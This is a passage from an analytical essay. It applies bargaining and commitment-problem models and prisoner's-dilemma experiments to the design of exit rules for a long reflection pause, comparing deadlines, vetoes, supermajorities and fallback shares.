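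If the declining side fights in the first round, it expects (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − δ) − *c*. If it keeps the peace, the best it can hope for is the whole good in the first round, followed in every later round by the smallest share it would accept without a fight, 1 − *p*₂ − *c*(1 − δ). Comparing the two totals and simplifying gives the condition for war:

δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)².

As δ rises, the left side of the inequality grows and the right side shrinks, so war becomes more likely. With chances of 0.5 and 0.7 and a cost of 0.1, the declining side fights only if the continuation probability exceeds about 0.72. The table compares this with the previous section's prisoner's dilemma, in which a party that defects faces permanent retaliation. The last column assumes that the rising side offers everything it can in the first round.

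| Continuation probability | Prisoner's dilemma: gain from holding back | Shifting power: declining side's gain from keeping the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.14 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 2.67 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 16 | −1.29 |

Equal parties in a prisoner's dilemma can expect future cooperation, but a declining party expects future rounds on bad terms. Each extra round gives that party more reason to fight while it can still get better terms. The rising side can delay the breakdown by giving up more at the start. At a continuation probability of 0.3, it can keep up to 0.48 of the disputed good in the first round without provoking a war. At 0.7, it can keep only 0.06, and at slightly higher probabilities even giving up everything is not enough. Tingley also tested the prediction in a laboratory and found substantial support.

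The strength of the effect depends on how we model the losses from war. The loss *c* is a fixed amount, so it becomes negligible beside a very long future, and a patient declining party would fight over even a tiny shift. If war instead destroys a fraction *k* of the whole flow, as in Powell's version, the condition becomes δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *k*/(1 − *k*). A longer future still makes war more likely, but only up to a point. With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.7, the declining party would not start a war that destroyed more than a sixth of the flow, however long the future. For a long reflection, the fractional version seems more accurate if a breach could permanently spoil the settlement of space, and the fixed version if a breach would bring only some decades of sanctions.

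In a pause with a set end date, the period after resumption matters most to a declining party. If shares of space are permanent, a party that enters that period with 0.3 instead of 0.5 bears the loss indefinitely. A treaty that committed the parties to deal with each other indefinitely after the pause would strengthen the threat of retaliation, which helps counter the last-period effect. But it could also give a declining party more reason to act early, unless it protected that party's share in the later dealings.

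### How well the premises fit

Powell doubts that power often shifts by more than the whole bargaining surplus, as his condition requires. Such a shift would be very large, and parties can usually do something about a coming decline. A state with a weakening economy, for example, can offset at least some of the effect by spending a larger share of its income on arms. He calls the practical importance of the mechanism an open question. The best statistical evidence he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power constrain their successors. Democrats, for instance, were more likely to impose rigid administrative procedures on state agencies when they thought their control was temporary. But a few seats can transfer control of a legislature overnight, and he warns that this evidence applies poorly to settings without strong institutions.

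Smaller shifts may matter too. Levy, writing on preventive war, argues that a limited shift can erode a state's bargaining leverage and trigger military action even if the rival never overtakes it. Slow changes can accumulate over a pause that lasts for centuries, though the declining party also has time to respond. Some technologies could also move the balance of power very quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's commitment problem to a world in which one state is about to develop superintelligence, and its author sees a significant risk of war before that happens. An agreement that allowed such work to continue during the pause would leave room for the kind of shift that Powell finds hard to imagine in ordinary politics.

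Arming to offset a decline is expensive, and Powell describes a separate mechanism in which a state attacks because deterring its rival year after year would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. President Eisenhower appears to have considered attacking the Soviet Union for this reason in 1953, when it did not yet have a large nuclear force. In the hundred-year example, a party whose power stayed at 0.5 throughout would get 0.55 by waiting and 0.40 by defecting at once. If guarding against the other side reduced its payoff from waiting by more than 0.0015 a year, it would prefer to defect even though its power was not declining.

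The models also assume that everyone can see the shift coming. Doran, whose theory of power cycles follows the rise and decline of major states, describes the turn as sudden and unexpected, coming at the moment of a state's greatest achievement. A party that does not foresee its decline has no reason to defect ahead of it. Suppose the party in the example thinks it may either decline steadily to 0.3 or stay at 0.5. If it has to decide on the first day, it defects only if it puts the chance of decline above 75 per cent. If it can watch for ten years and then be sure, it defects on the first day only if it puts the chance above about 91 per cent, because ten years of steady decline reduce its payoff from defecting by only 0.015. Uncertainty about a gradual decline thus gives a party reason to wait, though after 34 years of decline it no longer gains by defecting. A party that fears a sudden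 collapse cannot wait and see, so it has to decide on the forecast alone.

A state may defect even when it is not losing ground to others. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell imply that rising states keep the peace, because they gain by waiting. Yet Germany and Japan, which Monteiro and Debs class as weak and rising, went to war in the Second World War. A government may also act on its own prospects rather than its country's. In another of Powell's models, the faction in power starts a war that is bad for the state as a whole, because victory would improve the faction's chances of staying in office. A ruling party that expected to lose the next election could therefore threaten a long reflection, even if the balance of power between states stayed the same.

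Fearon assumes that the parties' motivations never change. Of his premises, this one fits a long reflection least well, because the purpose of the reflection is to change them. In the hundred-year example, the declining party cares only about its own share. Suppose it came to value its rival's share at a fraction *v* of its own. Defecting at once would then be worth 0.40 + 0.40*v* and waiting 0.35 + 0.75*v*, so it would keep the agreement if *v* were more than one seventh. In the case of late decline, *v* would have to be above about 0.29. Modest progress towards shared values could therefore remove the motive to defect, provided it came before the decline.

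But a party may not want to change its mind. Powell uses the term "soft-power commitment problem" for cases in which those in power accept a loss today to influence what their successors will want to do, without changing who holds power. A government that is sure of its creed might see the reflection this way. If it expects later generations to be talked out of that creed, it could launch early to take the decision away from them, even if its country would be stronger than ever when the reflection ends.

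## Fixed deadlines, open-ended pauses and exit by consent compared

We can compare exit rules using the hundred-year example, in which one party's power falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.3. The pause yields each party 0.0005 a year, the prize at resumption is worth 1, and a breach reduces each party's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens. With a fixed deadline in year 100, the declining party gets 0.35 by waiting and 0.40, or 0.05 more, by defecting on the first day.

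A shorter pause would remove this motive. The party loses a net 0.0015 for each year it waits, but it avoids the 0.1 loss from a breach if it waits until the end. It would therefore wait for any deadline up to year 66 but defect at the start if the deadline were later.

Suppose instead that the pause is open-ended, that both parties expect it to end in year 200, and that the decline continues at the same rate. The declining party would have a power of only 0.1 at resumption. Adding 200 years of yields makes waiting worth 0.20, so the gain from defecting at once rises to 0.20. The temptation also lasts longer. Until year 133, the party would do better by defecting than by waiting for the pause to end, compared with year 33 under the deadline. These results depend on the decline continuing. If the party's power levelled off at 0.3 in year 100, waiting until year 200 would be worth 0.40, the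 same as defecting at once.

Under a consensus exit rule, the declining party can trade its consent for a share of the prize. Suppose both parties are ready to resume in year 100. If the rising party ignores its rival's veto, it takes 0.7 of the prize and loses 0.1 from the breach, which leaves 0.60, so it would give up as much as 0.40 of the prize to get consent. The declining party needs to expect at least 0.35, because that plus its yields of 0.05 matches the 0.40 it could have had on the first day. Any share between 0.35 and 0.40 therefore keeps both parties in the agreement.

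| Exit rule | Declining party's payoff from waiting | Its gain from defecting at once | Who is tempted, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline in year 100 | 0.35 | 0.05 | Declining party, until year 33 |
| Open-ended, end expected in year 200 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Declining party, until year 133 |
| Consent in year 100 at a price of 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 | Rising party, in year 100, if its rival asks for more than 0.40 |

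A veto lets the pause survive a larger shift in power. With a deadline in year 100, the declining party stays if it expects to have at least 0.35 of the power by then, a fall of 0.15. With a veto, it stays if it expects to have at least 0.25, a fall of 0.25, because it could still demand 0.35 in return for its consent. If it expects to have less than 0.25, it defects at the start, as it would without a veto, because the rising party would break out rather than concede enough.

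### The price of consent

These figures rest on two assumptions that favour the veto: a party loses as much by ignoring a veto as by any other breach, and the veto holder has all the bargaining power.

The rising party will give up 0.35 only if it would lose at least 0.05 by ignoring the veto. Late in a reflection, the loss might be smaller. If nearly everyone believes the debate is finished, few governments will want to punish a party for overriding the last objector, though they might have punished the same launch severely in year 10.

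If the talks fail in year 100 and the rising party breaks out, the declining party takes 0.3 of the prize and loses 0.1, which leaves it with 0.20. An agreement saves the two parties 0.2 in total, so the declining party can receive anywhere between 0.20 and 0.40 for its consent, depending on how bargaining power divides the saving. In the model in Powell's handbook chapter, one side makes all the offers and keeps the whole saving, while its rival gets no more than it could have secured by fighting.

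| Share of the saving that goes to the veto holder | Price of consent in year 100 | Payoff from waiting | Largest fall in power at which it stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Three quarters | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

If the parties split the saving equally, the veto is worth no more to its holder than the deadline was. A weak bargainer is worse off with a veto, because a deadline would have given it 0.30 without anyone's agreement. The declining party may well be the weak bargainer, since it loses 0.0015 from a year's delay while the rising party gains 0.0025 and can let the talks drag on. Expecting the veto holder to get the full 0.40 therefore looks optimistic unless something else pressures the rising party to settle.

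The choice between a deadline and a veto also matters only if the penalty for a breach is between 0.075 and 0.15 for each party. In that range, a veto can prevent a defection that a deadline cannot. With a penalty of 0.15 or more, the declining party would keep to a deadline in year 100 anyway. With a penalty below 0.075, the two sides could not agree on terms, because the declining party would ask for more than 0.375 and the rising party would offer less.

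The veto holder can also trade its consent only once, and a rising party that has promised it 0.40 of the prize may later take back some of that share. It would be safer for the veto holder to demand concessions before the restraint lifts. The rising party might let its rival's fleet leave some years ahead of its own, or dismantle some of its launch capacity under inspection. States have made comparable concessions. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) cites demilitarized zones, which make a surprise attack harder, and armament programmes that states gave up to avoid a preventive war.

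### Could a small group keep the pause going for ever?

In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson argues that a long period of debate without large changes would alter what people value. Many would get used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group of them could block every proposal to end it, perhaps forever.

The example gives some reason to expect the rising party to be the hold-out. While power is shifting, the rising party gains from delay, and the declining party wants to settle early, when its consent is worth most. Suppose the rising party refuses to resume in year 100 and the declining party expects it to go on refusing until year 200. Even if the declining party could then obtain the full value of its consent, it would get only 0.20 of the prize, or 0.30 with its yields, and it would have done better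 to defect on the first day. With all the bargaining power, it would tolerate a pause of at most 133 years. So if a strong party could use its veto to prolong the pause, a weaker one might break the agreement long before it was clear whether the pause would last for ever.

Hanson's case is more troubling once power has settled, because money or territory might not persuade a group that values the pause for its own sake. Even with the modest yields in the example, a group would gain more from another 1,000 years of pause than from a 0.40 share of the prize.

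But a veto is worth only as much as the others would lose by ignoring it, which in the example is 0.1 each. A small group could hold everyone back indefinitely only if something made the loss from a breach much larger, such as a world government that punishes any launch. Tougher enforcement thus deters early defectors and gives late hold-outs more power. If each party lost 0.4 from a breach instead of 0.1, a party with 0.3 of the power could demand up to 0.7 of the prize for its consent. With that much enforcement, a fixed deadline alone would keep the declining party from defecting, so the parties wouldn't need the veto.

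Economists have studied a similar problem in committees that gather evidence and must decide when to stop. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012) models a group choosing between two options as evidence comes in. At each moment every member votes for one of the options or abstains, and the group decides once enough members back the same option. In the model, one extremely patient member can make the group deliberate forever only if the rule requires unanimity. A very patient member wants overwhelming evidence before voting, so under any other rule the group usually reaches the required number without that member's vote.

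A supermajority would therefore answer much of Hanson's objection, but it would also remove the protection that made a veto attractive to a declining party. Suppose ten parties have one vote each, and ending the pause takes eight votes. A single declining party can't demand anything in return for its consent, because the other nine can proceed without it. It would need two allies to block the vote, and the others could win over one of them with a better offer. The rule protects a declining party only if several parties are declining together and can trust one another.

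Unanimity doesn't always lead to too much deliberation either. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou 2023) studies a group that shares the same evidence about a yes-or-no question and loses utility for as long as it keeps looking. The stopping rule specifies which coalitions can end the search. The group learns too little if any member can end the search alone, and may learn too much if all must agree. Greater disagreement about what to do makes both problems worse. But members who share control gain less from waiting, because they can't be sure the group will use new evidence as they would like, so they are willing to stop sooner than if they decided alone. Zhou finds that a unanimous group learns more than every one of its members would have chosen individually only if the members fail to coordinate.

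A small group that had come to love the pause would not behave like Zhou's players, because continuing would benefit the group but is a burden to them. The parties to a long reflection might also disagree about what counts as evidence, while Zhou's players all draw the same conclusion from each new signal. His results on unilateral stopping seem more directly relevant. If any party can launch and nobody can stop it, every party can in effect end the pause alone, regardless of the treaty, and the likely danger is too little reflection.

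### Hold-outs and impatient parties

A hold-out may want the pause to end but refuse to agree in the hope of getting better terms. Where several parties have vetoes, each has an incentive to sign last. But the rising party loses 0.1 by breaking out, however many vetoes it ignores, so five veto holders could extract a total of only 0.1 beyond what their power would get them anyway, or 0.02 each. If each demands 0.03, the total is 0.15, and the rising party breaks out, which leaves everyone worse off.

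Kwiek's *Conclave* analyses a committee that votes repeatedly until one of two options gets enough support, where each round of delay leaves the members worse off. The median voter decides under simple majority, but a supermajority requirement shifts power to more extreme voters. In a long reflection, this could give the parties with the most unusual aims the most influence over the terms of exit, provided they were willing to endure a long deadlock.

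Impatient parties have the opposite problem. Suppose two parties each keep 0.5 of the power throughout, but one believes that leaving the stars unsettled wastes 0.002 of the prize's value every year, or 0.2 by year 100. For that party, waiting is worth 0.05 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.35 and defecting at once is worth 0.40, so its incentive to defect is the same as that of the party whose power was falling. A consensus exit rule strengthens this incentive, because the patient party can demand a larger share of the prize in return for agreeing to stop. If the patient party had all the bargaining power, it could take an extra 0.1 of the prize, and waiting would then be worth only 0.25 to the impatient party.

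Under majority rule, by contrast, a single extremely impatient member can lead the whole group to decide almost immediately in Chan and Suen's model. Suppose this member will accept option α on almost any evidence. A more patient member who leans towards β would like to learn more, but the evidence might swing towards α in the meantime, and the impatient member could then cast the deciding vote. To prevent that, the patient member votes for β at once. Members who lean towards α can reason the same way, so they all rush because they expect the others to.

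A supermajority prevents the rush as long as there are only a few such members. In *Deliberating Collective Decisions*, Chan, Suen and colleagues (2018) combine this model with related work and find that rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions. "Accurate" is well defined there because one option is better in each state of the world. Longer debate about ethics may not bring people nearer to a correct answer, though most advocates of a long reflection hope it would.

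Chan and Suen point out that members with little at stake behave much like impatient ones, and that members who want to stop will seek those with little at stake as allies. A state with no prospect of building probes might lose little if the reflection ended too soon, so a small concession could win its vote.

### Agreeing on the plan in advance

The parties could try to avoid these struggles by settling everything at the start, including the conditions for resumption and the shares. In *Collective Commitment*, Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici (2016) study when a group that foresees a bad outcome can avoid it by committing to a plan. They find that commitment may not help even if it takes no effort or resources and everyone is sure to keep it.

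One of their examples can easily be adapted to a gradual lifting of the restraint. Three equal blocs, A, B and C, decide by majority whether to open the asteroids to mining. If they do, interstellar probes have an even chance of proving feasible, in which case the blocs will vote on whether to launch them. A gains 1 from mining alone but loses 2 if probes follow. C loses 2 from mining alone but gains 1 if probes follow. B gains 1 from mining alone and 2 if probes follow. The table gives each bloc's expected payoff from three plans.

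| Bloc | Keep the asteroids closed | Open them and never launch probes | Open them and launch probes if feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |

Without any commitment, B and C would vote to launch probes if they became feasible. A and C foresee this, so they keep the asteroids closed. A might then propose to B that they open the asteroids and permanently ban probes, which both prefer to keeping the asteroids closed. But C can offer B a plan to open the asteroids and launch probes, which both prefer to A's plan. A can then point out to C that they would both be better off with the asteroids closed. Each plan loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle*.

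Roessler and colleagues prove that the problem is general when power is consistent, meaning that a coalition able to force through a decision when it comes up can also get its way when the group compares plans that differ only in that decision. Under this condition, if a plan beats the outcome the group would reach without commitment, both belong to a cycle.

A long reflection with a declining party does not meet the condition, because that party has half the power when the parties sign and will have less when they resume. Roessler and colleagues discuss such cases under the heading "law of the current strongest" and conclude that a commitment can then be valuable because it protects later decisions from those who have grown too powerful. Their proof does not cover whether the powerful will comply. The shift in power that makes the commitment valuable also gives the rising party the means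 to break it.

They offer two ways out of a cycle when power is consistent. One is to exclude plans that treat similar parties differently. In another of their examples, a trade reform will benefit one of three identical groups, and nobody knows which. A majority always prefers some plan that cancels the reform if a particular group turns out to be the winner. Once the groups rule out plans of this kind, the lasting reform beats every alternative. The other way is to have people compare plans from behind a *veil of ignorance*, as if they didn't know which position they would occupy.

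A general rule in the treaty could protect a declining party without naming it. Suppose no party's share may fall below 70 per cent of what its power at signing would have earned. In the example, this guarantees the declining party 0.35, just enough to remove its gain from defecting. The rising party would have reason to sign even if it knew the forecast, since it would get 0.70 from a completed pause and only 0.40 from a broken one.

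The parties would probably accept such a rule more readily early on. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) examines a committee that can approve a project only while its members lack full information. Even if they are infinitely patient, the members choose to stop learning, because more knowledge would destroy the agreement. Similarly, a division of space might win support while every party still has some chance of doing well under it, and lose that support once the losers know who they are. This risk favours settling shares before the reflection has gone far. It also gives parties who like the current terms a reason to cut the debate short if they fear what they might learn.

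### Mixed rules and who could manipulate them

A random end date would weaken the last-period effect but do little to reduce the incentive to defect for a party that is losing power. If the date were drawn from between year 50 and year 150, with every year equally likely, waiting would be worth 0.35 to that party, the same as under a fixed deadline in year 100. If the pause instead had a constant 1 per cent chance of ending each year, the party could always expect it to last about another hundred years, however long it had already waited. The party would then be tempted to defect until about year 110, when it would have little power left to lose.

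Whoever runs the draw could rig it or learn the result early, so the parties would need a public source of randomness that none of them controlled. They would also have to be ready to resume in any year, so factories and crews that inspectors might question midway through a fixed-term pause would look like ordinary preparation throughout.

Renewable terms let a party leave lawfully instead of defecting. Suppose the pause has 25-year terms and lapses unless both parties renew it. In year 25 the declining party can refuse and take 0.45 of the prize without breaching the agreement. Including its yields, that is worth 0.4625, so it has no reason to defect on the first day for 0.40. The agreement holds, but the reflection ends after 25 years unless the rising party promises the declining party enough to renew. The declining party would be as willing to continue to year 100 as to leave in year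 25 if it were promised 0.4125 of the prize. But in year 100 the rising party would rather break its promise than give up more than 0.40. It could credibly promise enough for a pause of 75 years.

If a majority could renew the pause over a party's objections, that party would face the same prospect as in an open-ended pause. If any one party could let the pause lapse, parties would make threats at each renewal date. The party best prepared to launch the day after a lapse would have the strongest threat, so every party would have a reason to prepare before each vote.

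One reason to require a high supermajority is that an early end cannot be undone. *Brexit* (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2021) studies an electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to take an irreversible step. It finds that setting the required majority too low can do much more harm than setting it too high, because voters may take the step quickly even though they would be better off never taking it. An earlier version of the paper (Moldovanu and Rosar, 2019) considers requiring the majority in two consecutive votes. This guards against a hasty exit even if the threshold is not exactly right, but it can cause wasteful delay. The earlier version also considers a rule under which either side needs a certain winning margin to settle the matter for good, and a narrower result leads to another vote. This rule can often avoid both problems.

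For a declining party, however, continuing the pause is irreversible. A vote to wait leaves the stars untouched, but the party cannot get back the power it loses before the next vote. The party in the example would lose 0.015 between two consecutive votes ten years apart. The rule would suit a long reflection better if the votes were close together, or if the treaty calculated shares from the date of the first successful vote.

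Under any voting rule, parties may also dispute who gets to vote. Roessler and colleagues mention research on clubs in which admitting new members dilutes the power of existing ones. A rising party could sponsor friendly new states, or divide itself into several members with a vote each. Fixing each party's voting weight at the start would prevent this, but the weights would seem increasingly unfair as populations changed over the centuries.

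The parties could instead make the end depend on a test. The CHERI post suggests making sure that people have answered key questions, such as those about cosmology and consciousness, and perhaps considering how much further technological progress to expect. It expresses scepticism that anyone could choose the right length in advance, so it proposes supplementing its time limit with a measure of how much new information and other people's arguments are still changing minds, and continuing the reflection as long as they are.

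This measure follows the purpose of the reflection more closely than a date does, but parties could distort it in either direction. In the example, the rising party gains from every year of delay, so it might keep funding new controversies or tell its citizens to report doubts they didn't have. A party that wanted to resume could instruct its citizens to say they had made up their minds. A government with enough control over schools and news could produce a settled opinion without anyone having reflected. Even without manipulation, the measure could stay high because opinions drift with fashion, or fall because people are bored. It would help to record which arguments changed people's minds and whether they still held the new view ten years later.

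Someone also has to decide whether the parties have passed the test. Chan and colleagues find that a balanced committee would unanimously prefer to let a moderate chairman decide when deliberation stops rather than require unanimity. An independent panel could fill the chairman's role in a long reflection, if the parties could agree on who is moderate. But control of the panel would then be nearly as valuable as control of the date. A party that fears decline would want to know who will appoint the panel in year 80, when its influence may have fallen. Long, staggered terms would make a quick takeover harder, but a persistent party could still replace every member over several centuries.

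The CHERI post adds a fallback that all parties accept in advance, for use if the reflection ends without a shared view. One version divides resources between groups by an agreed mechanism. Another gives control to whichever coalition wins under an agreed voting system. The second version would frighten a declining party, because a party with 0.3 of the power might be left out of the winning coalition and get nothing. Dividing resources limits how much it can lose.

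Neither party in the example gains by breaking the agreement if the deadline is year 100 and the fallback gives the declining party between 0.35 and 0.40 of the prize. The range is the same when the declining party negotiates a share in exchange for its consent, but with a fallback its share does not depend on its skill or patience as a bargainer. The parties could still agree to resume earlier or extend the pause, and the fallback would apply if those talks failed. Shares fixed in advance would remove the motive to defect only if the declining party expected the rising party to honour them.

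If a fallback set each party's share by population, parties would have a reason to increase their populations during the pause, and if it used industrial output, they would build factories they didn't need. A formula based on figures from the day of signing avoids this, but it rewards parties that build up their strength just before the treaty. A fallback could also be too generous to one side. If the declining party could count on 0.40 of the prize in year 100, it would refuse every extension that didn't leave it at least as well off, even if most people thought the reflection needed another fifty years.

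## Experiments with people

Economists have tested the last-period effect by paying students to play the prisoner's dilemma many times and varying what the players know about the final round. In a few other experiments, one player gains bargaining power partway through, as a rising party would during a pause. The stakes are a few dollars and the games take minutes, but the results show whether people respond to an approaching end, or to a coming loss of power, as the models assume.

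### Ten rounds with a known end

Backward induction predicts defection from the first round of a ten-round game. Selten and Stoecker tested this in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986) with 35 first-year students of economics and business at the University of Bielefeld. Each student played 25 ten-round games and changed opponents after every game. The players sat in separate rooms and gave their choices over an intercom. In each round, the players earned 60 pfennigs each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected. A lone defector earned 145, and the other player lost 50.

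The students learned to cooperate before they learned to defect near the end of a game. In the fifth game, only 5 of the 18 pairs cooperated for at least four rounds in a row and then stopped for good once either player defected. By the thirteenth game, 16 pairs followed this pattern, and in the last five games 99 per cent did.

The last-period effect then spread to earlier rounds. Between games 13 and 25, the average round in which students meant to defect fell from 9.2 to 7.4. When an opponent defected first, Selten and Stoecker inferred the intended round from the student's written reasons, expectations and earlier play. The students played in separate groups of six, and by the last game the average was 5.5 in one group and 9.0 in another. Three students, on principle, never planned to defect in these later games.

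Kreps and colleagues' reputation model predicts cooperation followed by a late collapse, but it predicts this from the first game, whereas these students needed about a dozen games to develop the pattern. Selten and Stoecker propose a simple learning rule instead. A player whose opponent defected first tends to plan an earlier defection next time. A player who defected first may plan to wait one round longer, since the opponent might have gone on cooperating. In a small group that follows this rule exactly, cooperation eventually disappears, though this could take a very long time. Selten and Stoecker think that a few departures from the rule might be enough to keep defection from spreading back to the first round.

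A long reflection would end only once, so governments could not learn from earlier ones when their rivals tend to defect. In this respect, the students' first games are a better guide than their last. That is only partly reassuring, because the last-period effect was small in those first games mainly because the students were cooperating little to begin with.

### Why experience can hide the unravelling

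Later experiments had mixed results on whether players learn to defect earlier or later. Andreoni and Miller, for example, found that the first defection came later as players gained experience. To find out why the results differed, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed the raw data from five earlier experiments, with 340 players in all, and ran a new experiment with students at New York University (*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2017).

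They conclude that players learn two things, which move the average round of first defection in opposite directions. Beginners switch between cooperation and defection. With practice, most settle on a *threshold strategy*, in which they cooperate until a chosen round or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. This removes stray defections from the early rounds, so the average first defection comes later. Meanwhile, players who already use threshold strategies start to choose earlier rounds, because the best reply to someone who will defect from round seven is to defect from round six.

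In games of eight rounds or more, threshold strategies accounted for less than half of play in the first game. By the last game, they accounted for more than three quarters in all but one version. Embrey and colleagues found that once players had settled on such strategies, the first defection moved earlier in every data set.

Their new experiment had four versions, with either four or eight rounds and either a mild or a strong temptation to defect. Each student played 20 or 30 games of one version. To compare the versions, Embrey and colleagues consider a player who can either defect throughout or cooperate until the other player defects. They calculate the minimum probability the player must assign to the opponent being a conditional cooperator for cooperation to be the better choice. The second column of the table gives this probability, worked out from their formula.

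| Version | Chance of a cooperative opponent needed | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Four rounds, strong temptation | 85% | Fell quickly to about 20% |
| Eight rounds, strong temptation | 39% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Four rounds, mild temptation | 41% | Mostly between 40% and 60% |
| Eight rounds, mild temptation | 19% | Rose to nearly 90% |

One of the two middle versions is twice as long as the other, but they require almost the same belief and produced almost the same amount of cooperation. These results suggest that length matters mainly because more rounds make cooperation more valuable. Researchers often suppose instead that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back from a distant end.

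In the ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the required chance is only about 6 per cent. If a lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 100, no chance is high enough, and the game must last at least 50 rounds before cooperation can be worthwhile. A longer pause therefore helps only if the parties gain something worthwhile each year. In the hundred-year example, extra years would add very little.

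Unravelling had begun even in the version most favourable to cooperation. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten games. Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. Most simulated players still cooperated in the first round after long experience, but by the thousandth game the cooperation rate was about 20 per cent in round four, 9 per cent in round five and 1 per cent in round eight. When the same simulated players faced the strong temptation, cooperation fell below 10 per cent in fewer than 50 games. Cooperation therefore collapsed much faster under the stronger temptation, even though the players learned in the same way.

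Embrey and colleagues cite two experiments, by Reuben and Suetens and by Cabral and colleagues, that separate strategic cooperation from a desire to return kindness. Both found that players cooperated mainly for strategic reasons, so much of the cooperation that disappears in the last rounds was probably strategic too. Some of the fall could still come from people who like to return kindness but become pessimistic about their partners.

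### Fixed and random ends of the same expected length

A higher continuation probability makes a game longer on average, so people might cooperate more just because they expect more rounds. Dal Bó (2004), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the effect of expected length from that of an uncertain end in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. In the other half, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the game continued with a probability of zero, one half or three quarters, so the average lengths were also one, two and four rounds. No two students met in more than one game.

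The table gives the percentage of players who cooperated in each of the first four rounds of the longest games. It leaves out each player's first three games, when players did most of their learning.

| Round | Game ends after round four | Three-quarters chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

In the last round of the fixed-length games, players cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. They already cooperated less than players in the die-ended games in the first round, when both groups could expect the same number of rounds to come. They evidently anticipated the last round and held back from the start. In the shorter games, they cooperated 13 per cent of the time in round one and 7 per cent in round two, compared with 31 and 26 per cent when a die determined the end.

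Dal Bó also tested the threshold for cooperation directly. He set the continuation probability at 0.5 and used two sets of payoffs whose thresholds, by the formula given earlier, are about 0.54 and 0.45. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds where the probability was just too low, and in 19 per cent where it was just high enough. So the players responded to a fairly small change in incentives, although most still failed to cooperate when they could have.

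A random end made cooperation more common, but even with a three-quarters chance of another round, both players cooperated in at most about a quarter of rounds and both defected in nearly half. The students also knew the exact chance of continuing, which never changed. Governments in an open-ended pause would have to guess how likely it was to continue, and each might guess differently.

Partners in these games had time to build up some trust. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which each round had a 0.9 probability of being followed by another. Players cooperated in 55 per cent of their choices when they kept the same partner, and in 6 per cent when they changed partners after every round. States in a long reflection would be like the players who kept the same partner, since they would go on facing the same few rivals.

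### One long game instead of many short ones

*The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) seems to contradict Dal Bó. In the experiment, 80 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, each played one long game, with ten pairs under each of four rules. One group knew that the game would end after round 22. A second group knew only that there would be at least 22 rounds. The other two groups also played at least 22 rounds, after which the game continued with a probability of one sixth in one group and five sixths in the other.

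Normann and Wallace report cooperation over all 22 rounds and over the first 19. The figures for the last three rounds follow from these.

| What the players knew | Rounds 1–19 | Rounds 20–22 | All 22 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game ends after round 22 | 44% | 27% | 42% |
| It lasts at least 22 rounds | 49% | 67% | 51% |
| After round 22 it continues with a chance of 1/6 | 62% | 48% | 60% |
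| After round 22 it continues with a chance of 5/6 | 62% | 55% | 61% |

None of the differences in average cooperation was statistically significant. The late fall in cooperation was significant only where players knew when the game would end, but it was nearly as large where the game had a one-sixth chance of continuing (about 14 percentage points, compared with about 18). This makes some sense, because a game that will very probably stop after round 22 is similar to one that certainly will.

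Most of the conflict with Dal Bó comes from comparing average cooperation rates over games of very different length. The last round is a quarter of a four-round game, but even a strong last-period effect in the final three of 22 rounds hardly changes the average. If players who knew when the game would end had cooperated as often in the last three rounds as before, their average would have risen by only about two percentage points.

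That leaves a gap of about 18 points between the fixed and random ends in the first 19 rounds, which may be real or due to chance. Among the pairs who knew when the game would end, one cooperated in all 44 of its choices and another in just one. With that much variation and only ten pairs in a group, even a large difference is hard to detect. The four groups were also in much the same position for most of the game, since every player knew there would be at least 22 rounds, whereas in Dal Bó's random games any round might be the last.

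Experience also widened the gap between the two rules. In the first game of Dal Bó's experiment, players cooperated 40 per cent of the time with the three-quarters chance of another round and 32 per cent with the four-round limit. In the tenth game, the figures were 46 and 21 per cent. Normann and Wallace's students played only one game, so they could not learn from earlier ones. A later version of their paper, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2011), suggests that people may need to repeat the whole game before backward induction has much effect.

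One finding is harder to reconcile with the theory. With the payoffs used, cooperation requires at least a 0.31 probability that the game continues, so it should have been possible when that probability was five-sixths and impossible when it was one-sixth. But the two groups cooperated at nearly the same rate. Newcomers to the game apparently paid little attention to how likely it was to continue.

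Since the parties to a long reflection would also be newcomers, a published deadline might do most of its harm in the last stretch. The length of that stretch is unclear. In Normann and Wallace's experiment it was three rounds out of 22, and in Selten and Stoecker's it was three or four rounds out of ten by the final games. If the harm covers a fixed share of the pause, a century-long pause would end with more than a decade of bad years. If it covers a fixed number of rounds, the length of the bad period depends on how quickly the parties can observe a breach and respond.

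### When the players do not share the same knowledge of the end

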